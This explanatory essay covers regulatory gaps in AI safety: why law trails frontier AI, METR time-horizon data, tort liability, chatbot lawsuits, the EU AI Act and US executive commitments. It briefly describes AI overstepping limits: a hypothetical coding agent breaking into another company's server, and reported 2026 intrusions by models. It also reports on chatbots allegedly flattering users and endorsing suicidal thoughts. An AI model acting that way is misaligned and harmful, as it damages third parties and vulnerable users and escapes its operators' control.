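# Regulatory gaps in AI safety: why binding rules lag behind AI risks

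## What a regulatory gap is and why law trails technology

A regulatory gap is a risk that no binding rule covers, or that a rule covers on paper but not in practice. A binding rule is a legal duty that a court or regulator can enforce with a penalty or an order. In AI safety, the term "regulatory gap" mostly concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and the few companies that develop them. The main worries are that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems on a large scale, or act against the wishes of the people running it.

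Much of what developers do about these risks rests on voluntary commitments, which are promises about testing, security or disclosure that no law requires them to make. Customers and journalists can press a company to keep its promises, and a company that misleads the public about its own conduct may break ordinary laws against deception. But a company can also rewrite a promise once it becomes expensive, and usually no regulator can stop it.

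### Three forms of gap

The simplest kind of regulatory gap is a missing rule. Suppose a developer finds that a model it uses only internally can plan a serious cyberattack, and no law requires the developer to tell anyone. Even if a regulator learned of this from the press, it would have no rule to enforce until a new law was passed.

Every rule has a trigger, a fact that brings a case under it, such as the sale of a product, a number of users, or an amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). A risk can arise without the trigger, and this kind of gap is harder to spot because a statute on the subject already exists. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) uses a stock example from legal philosophy, a ban on vehicles in a park. If the ban is meant to keep the park quiet and its air clean, it misses a noisy hover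 car that flies over the park and covers an imaginary silent car that could hurt nobody. A compute threshold can likewise miss a smaller model that reaches a dangerous level of skill through better training methods, and cover a large one that is good at nothing dangerous.

Some rules apply but can't be enforced, because the regulator lacks the staff, access or legal power to detect any violations and act on them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by the American law professor Gregory Dickinson, cites a 2025 finding by the US Government Accountability Office of a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise, which uncompetitive pay makes hard to fix.

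These failures look much the same from outside because in each case something goes wrong and no one is held responsible, but they need different remedies. A legislature that mistakes weak enforcement for a missing rule will pass another statute that nobody can enforce.

### Where in a model's life a rule applies

Training comes first and takes weeks or months of computation in large data centers. A rule at this stage can require the developer to notify a government or protect the model against theft. Such a rule acts early, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Testing follows, though in practice it overlaps with training. Rules for testing can require developers to run particular tests or publish the results. Their usefulness depends on how well outsiders can check what the developer reports.

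Many developers then use the model inside the company, to write code and run experiments, before the public can use it. This internal deployment may go on for months or never lead to a release. A law triggered by the sale or supply of a product does not cover it. A developer can release a model in two ways. It may offer the model as a service on its own computers, so that it can change or withdraw the model later, or it may publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can keep a copy for good. In the last stage, companies known as deployers build the model into products, and members of the public use it for whatever they like. Most older law applies at this stage, because this is where injured customers and identifiable wrongdoers appear.

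Independent evidence also tends to arrive late. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, is one of the main sources. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives estimates only for models that are already public, and its list is not meant to be a complete record of the most capable ones. It reports that a single evaluation takes one to two weeks of work or more. A lawmaker who relies on published measurements is therefore seeing results for older models, and perhaps not for the most capable ones.

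### Knowledge, control and speed

The classic account of why control comes late is David Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could still change its course easily, but nobody can tell which effects will need controlling. By the time the effects are plain, too much of the economy depends on the technology for change to be easy. Writers call this the dilemma of control, or Collingridge's dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the lack of early knowledge to the fact that a young technology is still changing. Its effects become visible only as people deploy it, scale it up and build other things around it.

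Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writing on responsible innovation often refers to Collingridge without engaging deeply with the work. That is a pity, because the book also offers a remedy for the dilemma. Collingridge advised making decisions that people can later reverse or correct, rather than relying on better forecasting, and watching for what makes a mature technology rigid: entrenched interests, competition, long lead times and scale.

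Frontier AI has all of those. But the dilemma is more serious at some stages of a model's life than at others. A developer needs only an afternoon to switch off a model that it hosts itself, which would not be enough time to shut down a power station or a motorway network. But it cannot recall weights once they are published. The advice about reversibility therefore matters most for release, and is a reason for caution there even when the evidence of danger is thin.

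Collingridge's argument would hold even if legislatures worked quickly. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, the American legal scholar Gary Marchant (2011) argues that technology is accelerating while the institutions that might oversee it may even be slowing down. He says legislatures are gridlocked, courts take years, and rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that agencies must produce so much analysis and survive so many challenges that they avoid revising their rules. This mismatch is usually called the pacing problem. According to Marchant, it leaves some problems under increasingly outdated frameworks and others without any meaningful oversight. These correspond roughly to the missed trigger and the absent rule.

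American food law shows how long a mismatch can last. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. The ban, known as the Delaney Clause, made sense when people believed that carcinogens were rare and that manufacturers could keep them out of food. Researchers soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that traces of potential carcinogens turn up in almost everything people eat. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts repeatedly ruled that only Congress could change the wording. Congress did so in 1996, 38 years after passing the ban.

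### When a rule and a technology come apart

Bennett Moses objects that the picture of a race between law and technology treats both as single things at some measurable stage of progress, and that most inventions, such as the electric can opener, call for no legal response. An earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, makes the point more bluntly by noting that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. On this view, the useful question about a new technology is which specific legal problem it creates, if any.

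Bennett Moses identifies four legal problems that new technology can create. A new kind of conduct may need a special law. It may be unclear how an existing rule applies to that conduct. The rule may cover too much or too little once the conduct exists. Or the rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true, as with the Delaney Clause. This list is more helpful than the race metaphor because it helps identify what work each problem requires and who should do it. For example, a legislature can pass a special law, while a court or an agency can clarify how an existing rule applies.

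Careful drafting can only partly prevent this. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a word like "vehicle" has a clear core meaning but uncertain cases at the edge, such as bicycles and roller skates. Drafters can address those cases by adding definitions. Friedrich Waismann identified a harder problem: a case can always arise that nobody imagined when choosing the words. Before in vitro fertilization, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother, so no one drafting a custody rule had reason to specify which of the two "mother" meant. Bennett Moses concludes that "technology-neutral" wording, which is often recommended, may treat existing technologies fairly but cannot guarantee the same for later ones. The whole system of agencies, courts and law reform bodies has to adapt.

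The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls the resulting condition regulatory disconnection and distinguishes two kinds. In descriptive disconnection, the words of a rule no longer match the technology or the way people use it. In normative disconnection, the words may still fit, but the technology has called into question the balance of values behind them. A rule that treats AI models as products which a company finishes, sells and leaves alone becomes descriptively disconnected once the models change every few weeks and do much of their work inside the company that develops them. Amending a definition might fix that mismatch, but it would not settle whether a society wants AI to carry out AI research at all, which is a question about values.

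The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the most AI-specific version of this problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities advance quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may impose ineffective or unnecessary measures, while one that waits may be unprepared. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, which concerns how technology becomes harder to change over time. But a government would face the evidence dilemma even if it could still change everything easily, because the evidence may be out of date before anyone can use it.

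Measurement is a good example. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its current test set that last eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In May it began to warn that its estimates were unreliable for tasks that take people longer than 16 hours, because the set had too few hard tasks. By November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had written in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

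### How far AI moves while a law is on its way

METR's tests of AI agents put rough numbers on the pacing problem. METR times human experts on a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which means METR would expect it to succeed about half the time at a task that takes a skilled person that long.

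From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, according to METR. If a law takes *t* months to arrive and the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* in that time. The table applies this to three delays. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier developers, took 12 months from introduction to force. The main duties in the draft SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would take effect after 18 months. The European Union's AI Act took 64 months from proposal to enforceable rules for general-purpose models. It is uncertain whether the seven-month pace still holds, so the outer columns show the growth if the doubling time is half or twice that.

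| Delay | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (SB 53) | 3.4 doublings, about 11 times | 1.7 doublings, about 3.3 times | 0.9 doublings, about 1.8 times |
| 18 months (draft SAFE AI Act) | 5.1 doublings, about 35 times | 2.6 doublings, about 6 times | 1.3 doublings, about 2.4 times |
| 64 months (AI Act) | 18.3 doublings, about 320,000 times | 9.1 doublings, about 565 times | 4.6 doublings, about 24 times |

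At the seven-month pace, the horizon would grow from GPT-5's level to about seven and a half hours, roughly a working day, during a 12-month wait. Over 64 months, it would grow from fifteen seconds to more than two hours. The 320,000 figure is best read as a warning about how fast exponential growth compounds, since seven months was the measured pace for most of the AI Act's 64 months. In every column, including the slow one, a five-year process will almost certainly lose touch with the technology, while a one-year process may or may not.

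METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double looks more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November 2026 reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also change if METR's more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that the reanalysis did not test. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, across 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,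 although both count as a tenfold gain.

The sharpest criticism of METR's chart concerns ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to about five doublings, or three years at the seven-month pace, but it would not change how many doublings occur while a law is being passed. Slower growth is the more serious objection because it would reduce that number, which is why the table includes the right-hand column.

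A time horizon measures a model's capability, not its danger. The two overlap in some of METR's tasks, which involve cybersecurity, but the measure does not estimate whether a model can help with a pathogen, how well its safeguards work, or who has access to it. Some rules also become outdated faster than others as the time horizon doubles. A rule that requires a named test or lists worrying skills may be obsolete after two doublings, while a duty to report serious accidents is as usable after nine as it was before.

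### Can courts and general law keep up without new rules?

Dickinson argues that hasty statutes are a greater danger than slow ones, because general law against fraud, negligence and broken contracts has adapted to one technology after another. In Dickinson's view, legislators cannot know which experiments a rule will prevent. They also lack expertise, so they rely on the largest companies, which then help to write rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet. Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy act, which legislators passed in a hurry to avoid a ballot initiative, using some wording from industry lobbyists. Once a detailed rule is in place, ossification keeps it there. Dickinson therefore treats slow rulemaking as a reason to write fewer rules, whereas Marchant treats it as a reason to find new legal tools.

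Courts sometimes handle new technology well without a specific statute. When Mary Sue and Junior Davis divorced in Tennessee, they disagreed about what should happen to their frozen embryos, and no statute settled the matter. As Bennett Moses recounts, the trial judge treated the embryos as children and awarded custody to the wife. An appeals court then gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court held that embryos fit neither of the available legal categories, persons and property, but deserved special respect. It decided to weigh the two parties' interests. Disputes of this kind continued afterwards, but the judges had built a workable approach from general principles.

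Genetic testing made it unclear whom the Americans with Disabilities Act protected. The act forbids employers with 15 or more employees to discriminate over a disability, which it defines as an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity. When tests became able to show a healthy person's risk of future disease, the federal agency in charge of the act took the position, in 1995, that it protected such people. The Supreme Court later read the present tense of "limits" to exclude disabilities that are merely potential. Bennett Moses explains that this reading seems to have ruled out the agency's view. An employer could then probably dismiss a worker freely for fear of future illness, even though it could be liable if it wrongly believed the worker was already impaired. Congress had to pass a separate statute on genetic discrimination in 2008.

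The comparison partly supports Dickinson. The court with no statute to apply adapted, while the court bound by a particular verb did not, so a badly worded statute can be worse than none. But the Davis case also had features that frontier AI often lacks. Both parties were known, the embryos stayed safely frozen while the courts decided, and a mistake would have harmed one family. In Dickinson's AI examples, such as defamation by chatbots, deepfakes and manipulative website design, someone also suffers an injury, notices it and can sue. When a company deploys a dangerous model internally, nobody outside can sue because nobody outside knows about it. And if a model helped to cause a mass-casualty attack, damages awarded years later would exceed what any developer could pay and would come too late for the victims. General law is most useful where harms are visible, limited and possible to compensate,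 so the case for special rules is strongest at the stages before release.

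## Before 2023: laws for products, uses and human offenders

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, neither the European Union nor the United States had a statute for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Both had many older laws that applied to what people did with these models, but lawmakers had written those laws for finished products with known uses, and for injuries and crimes traceable to a person or company. Those assumptions hold for only some uses of general-purpose models.

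### Finished products and known uses

Product safety law requires manufacturers to make sure, before they sell a toy or a lift in Europe, that it is safe when people use it as intended or in other ways the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. This works because the product stays the same, so an engineer who tests one lift learns a lot about the next thousand. An engineer learns much less from testing a general-purpose model, because its foreseeable uses include most of what people do with words and computers, and the developer may replace it with a new version a few weeks later.

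Medical regulators start from the purpose that the seller declares. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices covers software that its manufacturer specifically intends for a medical purpose, but not general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it. American law also defines a medical device by its intended use. In autumn 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive. They argue that this was in effect practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A company selling an app specifically to plan such schedules would probably have had to satisfy a regulator first.

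Aviation and finance work in a similar way. Aviation authorities approve each aircraft design and any significant change to it. In the United States, bank supervisors told banks in 2011 to check that each of their models suited the way they used it, and lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. These regulators are powerful within their own sectors. An airline could not let a chatbot fly its planes just because the rules don't mention chatbots. But the regulators' authority over a model begins when someone brings it into their sector, and until then they have little reason to examine it.

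### False claims and traceable injuries

Consumer protection law is broader because it applies to almost any trade. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and the states can act against deceptive practices, which mislead consumers about something that matters to them. They can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Both tests fit a chatbot that gives its own users dangerous advice. They fit less well when the victims have never dealt with the company, as would be the case for most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease.

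Eight state attorneys general relied on this kind of law when they sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. As evidence, they cite the app's age ratings and an unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of OpenAI's computing power to safety research. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. If the states win, voluntary commitments will have more legal force than they seem to, because a company that breaks one may have deceived its customers. But companies could then reduce their legal exposure by promising less.

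A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed in it, and thereby caused the damage. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. Plaintiffs often prove a design defect by describing a safer design that the manufacturer could have used. That is hard when the harm came from a sentence that a model generated and nobody designed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, as saying that when a generative model produces an answer, its makers do not know precisely why it used some words rather than others. Plaintiffs have therefore focused on aspects of the product that people clearly did design, such as the lack of age checks or the model's tendency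 to flatter users.

The legal scholar Kaminski notes in *The Developing Law of AI* that harms from AI tend to be systemic and hard to trace to a cause, and that some are still only risks of future harm. Courts can do little about such risks until someone has been injured.

### Computer crime and intent

The main American statute on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without authorization. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, the intruder must also know that the access is unauthorized. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It spread faster than Morris expected and brought thousands of computers to a halt. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction under the American act in 1991, ruling that the act required intent to get into the computers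 but not intent to cause damage.

With an AI agent, even that much intent can be missing. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to finish some software, and the agent breaks into another company's server to fetch something it needs. The programmer intended neither the access nor the damage, and a court cannot convict the agent because it is not a legal person. If the programmer had ordered the break-in, the ordinary rule would apply, because the agent would be the programmer's tool. A programmer who knew that the agent was almost certain to break in might also be guilty. But the offense does not cover carelessness, which is the most likely human failing when an autonomous agent goes wrong.

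The same gap exists for companies. American courts can attribute an employee's intentions to the employer, but a model is not an employee, and nobody has established that it has intentions in the legal sense. Victims of computer crime can also sue for compensation under the 1986 act, but Congress expressly excluded suits over the negligent design of software. For those, victims would have to sue under ordinary negligence law. These problems were hypothetical until the summer of 2026, when models broke into outside organizations.

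### The AI Act proposal of April 2021

The European Commission's 2021 proposal, *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, became the EU's AI Act. *Artificial intelligence act*, a legislative briefing on the proposal, calls it the first attempt anywhere at a "horizontal" law on AI, one that applies across all sectors. Such a law might have closed the gaps between sector regulators, but the Commission borrowed its method from product safety law, including the idea of an intended purpose. The proposal defined this as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents were the evidence of that use.

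Purpose then decided the level of risk:

- The Commission wanted to ban a few uses outright, such as social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.
- It classed as high-risk any AI that served as a safety component in certain regulated products, along with listed uses in eight areas, among them education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers would have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight, and then show before sale that they had done so.
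- A lighter duty covered systems that talk to people or generate realistic fake images. Here the provider or user would mostly have to tell people that they were dealing with AI.
- All other AI faced no new obligations beyond voluntary codes of conduct.

In 2021, sorting AI by purpose made sense for most commercial systems. A system that scored loan applications did nothing else, so its purpose was a fair guide to its potential harm. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that policymakers had spent a decade fitting their tools to such predictive systems, and that generative AI departs from the old assumptions in its training, outputs and supply chain. The paper's first recommendation is still that regulation should target use cases and impact, though it criticizes how existing rules do this.

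The Commission's list of high-risk uses did not cover models with no particular purpose, so a developer could sell access to one without any of the high-risk duties. Those duties would arise only when another company turned the model into, say, a recruiting tool. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021) explains that a company that changed a system's intended purpose could take on the provider's obligations. That company would then have to account for training data it had never seen, while the developer, which had the data and could change the model, would have few obligations to it under the regulation.

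The Commission could have foreseen this problem, since OpenAI had been offering its GPT-3 model to selected customers for ten months when the Commission published its draft. The Commission also could not easily have corrected the problem later. The draft let it add high-risk uses without new legislation, but only within the eight areas, and the ability to find security flaws in other people's software fits none of them. In November 2021 the Council, which represents the member states, drafted a clause providing that putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring it under the regulation. Legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models before they finished the Act.

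Kaminski's criticism of risk regulation as a method also applies here. Kaminski argues that regulators who choose this method have already decided that society will develop and use the technology, and that it needs only minor adjustments. That is probably right for a loan-scoring system, but nothing in the 2021 draft prompted anyone to ask whether it is right for a frontier model.

### One model as tutor, recruiter and programmer

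Suppose that at the end of 2022 a developer sells access to a single model, and three companies build on it. One makes a tutor for children, another makes a tool that screens job applicants, and the third makes an agent that writes and runs code with little supervision, which would have been rather ahead of its time. The table lists the main American rules then in force and what the Commission's draft would have added in Europe.

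| Use | Main American law in late 2022 | When it applied | Under the Commission's 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor for children | Children's privacy law; consumer protection | Before collecting data from a child under 13; after a misleading claim | Telling users it is AI; high-risk only if it assessed students for a school |
| Screener of job applicants | Employment discrimination law | After the employer had rejected people unlawfully | High-risk, with checks before sale |
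| Autonomous coding agent | Contract and negligence; computer-crime law if a person meant to break in | After the damage | At most, telling users it is AI |

The hiring screener gets the most attention. An American employer can be liable for a neutral-looking test that disproportionately excludes one group if the employer cannot justify using it. The same rule applies to paper tests and neural networks. New York City went further in 2021 with a law requiring an independent bias audit before an employer used an automated hiring tool, although the city did not start enforcing it until July 2023. Lawmakers had long experience with unfair hiring and knew what to look for.

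The coding agent is the least regulated of the three, even though it is the only one that can take actions on other people's computers. The difference in treatment reflects how familiar each harm was more than how large it might be. No row covers the model before the three companies bought access, when the developer was testing it or using it internally.

### The case for leaving the law alone

Many people think this arrangement is about right. In the book *Permissionless Innovation*, Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, made an influential case that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that the law should step in when there is good evidence of serious harm. Courts and agencies can already award damages, order recalls and punish fraud, whatever the technology. The hiring example supports Thierer's view, since a discrimination law that Congress wrote decades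 earlier covered the screener.

A rule that responds to actual harm is also based on better information. A court in an injury case knows what the product did and to whom, while someone writing a rule about future models has to guess. The Commission guessed wrong in 2021, even though it had far more time and expert advice than most legislatures have. Wrong guesses hurt small companies most, as Dickinson also argues.

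In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. They argue that the better defenses come later, in email filters, in browsers and at the recipient's bank. Keeping powerful models out of most hands, a policy they call nonproliferation, would do little for these defenses. Their later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls such a policy brittle because it depends on "a single chokepoint".

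They endorse existing law less strongly than it may sound. They want policymakers to "invest heavily" in resilience, and warn that governments that don't may be forced into harsher measures. A review of their first essay in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that they oppose what they see as overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Their argument does not cover laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

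Their point about email seems right, and it would apply to much ordinary misuse. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where the later lines of defense include vaccine factories and hospital beds, which take years to build. They also describe their picture of AI as the median outcome, but a policy on catastrophic risk has to work for outcomes far from the median, and resilience may or may not be enough for those.

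The argument about incumbents applies to liability as well as regulation, so leaving matters to the courts does not reliably protect small firms either. In 2025 an American court allowed a claim to proceed that Google was liable as a maker of component parts, because its technology lay behind another company's chatbot. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worries that any developer that lets others build on its model could face strict liability for their products. Developers might respond by keeping their models to themselves, which would concentrate the industry further.

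### When losses exceed the defendant's assets

Critics of tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) complain that it always comes too late. Its defenders answer that damages do more than compensate victims, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take care beforehand. This incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company can pay. If a developer has $20 billion, a disaster that costs $1 trillion is no worse for its shareholders than one that costs $20 billion.

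The American law professor Gabriel Weil accepts this and still wants liability at the center of AI policy. According to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that compensation would not be feasible. Weil proposes charging for them in advance, through punitive damages (a sum on top of compensation) in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

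Some invented figures show how that would work. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $1 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $100 million. Victims could recover at most $20 billion, so the developer's expected liability is only $2 million, which leaves $98 million of expected harm that it does not pay for. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a related but survivable accident that does $50 million of damage. To make the developer bear the whole risk, a court hearing the accident case would have to add $9.8 billion ($98 million divided by 1/100) to the damages.

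That award would be 196 times the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional, and courts ordinarily reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, lists the limits on punitive damages and the general requirement that victims prove negligence as the two main failings of current law. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes to treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities so dangerous that people who undertake them are liable for the harm however careful they were. Later versions of the plan, which the Berkman Klein Center outlines in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, include compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

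Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung doubt that liability can do so much, and see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments set up proper regulation. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Liability also doesn't require a regulator to identify the right precaution in advance.

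The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the 1 in 10,000 estimate. A jury that had spent weeks on a $50 million accident would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, and an estimate ten times higher would raise the award to $98 billion, nearly five times what the developer owns. The scheme also depends on a smaller accident coming first, because otherwise the developer pays no damages before the disaster. Van der Merwe and colleagues seem more accurate about current law, though Weil's version would be a real improvement on it for accidents that a company can survive.

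### The chatbot suits and new European rules

Courts have begun to test how these laws apply to deaths connected with chatbots. The leading case concerned Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager who died by suicide after forming an attachment to a character on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented personalities. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of his mother's claims go forward. The judge treated the app as a product for claims arising from its design, and was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech. Goldman thinks the ruling is badly wrong, because nobody can discuss a chatbot app's defects without discussing what the chatbot says. The ruling settled little, since a judge at that stage decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Character.AI had agreed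 in principle to settle this and similar suits, with no admission of liability in the filings.

The next large test is in San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without enough safety testing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covers eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service", and if the court agrees, the strict liability claims may fail.

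Other suits involve harm to people besides the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT, and his estate and hers have brought separate cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to pause the case over his suicide while the state case over the killing proceeds. A woman has also sued over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defense that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. A developer would very likely offer the same defense after a terrorist attack, so the court's view of it matters well beyond this case.

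Plaintiffs who win may collect little if the defendant has run out of money. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Besides facing lawsuits, the company was losing $8–9 million a month, mostly from the cost of running its chatbots, according to court papers cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company set out to sell its business, and CBS News reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million, less than half of the debt, for a license to its intellectual property.

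Bankruptcy also pauses pending lawsuits against a company. When the voice-generation company Lovo filed for bankruptcy in May 2026, a judge paused a case that two actors had brought against it, with a hearing less than three weeks away. Lovo listed assets of $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). OpenAI and Google are not in that position, but a company the size of Lovo can easily make an AI product that hurts people.

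The European Commission tried to make such claims easier to prove. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

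A revised Product Liability Directive did pass, and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, a point still in dispute in San Francisco. Victims can claim for medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury. Courts can order disclosure, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes damage to property or data used only for work. If the coding agent in the earlier example wiped a company's database, the company would still have to rely on its contract and on national negligence law.

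## 2023: voluntary promises and computing power as a legal trigger

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. By the end of that year, fifteen companies had made safety promises to the White House, President Biden had ordered the largest developers to report to the government, and negotiators in Brussels had agreed to add general-purpose models to the AI Act. Under both the order and the act, whether a model was covered depended on the computing power used to train it.

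### Promises to the White House

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced commitments from seven companies on July 21: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight promises. Companies would search their models, with help from outside experts, for dangerous abilities, including helping with biological weapons, discovering software flaws and copying themselves. They would also publish reports on what each new model could do, guard unreleased weights against theft, and share information about risks with governments and one another. The last promise was to use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

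The July text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. It therefore left out every model then on the market, and included no way to measure "more powerful". The promises to test and to publish covered public releases, so a company could use a model internally for months without doing either. Only the promise about weights clearly covered unreleased models.

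Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to ExecutiveBiz's *8 Companies Commit to White House's Responsible AI Development Efforts*. The July wording would have required almost nothing of them, because few were likely to overtake GPT-4. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead uses each company's own most advanced model as the comparison.

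The technology news site VentureBeat pointed out at the time that none of the promises were enforceable. The companies meant them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed any, and companies have kept some of the promises better than others.

### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, Biden turned part of the list into a legal duty. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, so Biden did not need a new vote in Congress. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that it intended to. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how they were protected, and report the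 results of their safety tests.

The order defined these models by what they could do. A model qualified if it performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons or evading human control. It qualified even if the public version had safeguards. But a company planning a training run can't know whether the resulting model will fit that description. Until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria, the order therefore used training compute as a stand-in, with a threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data.

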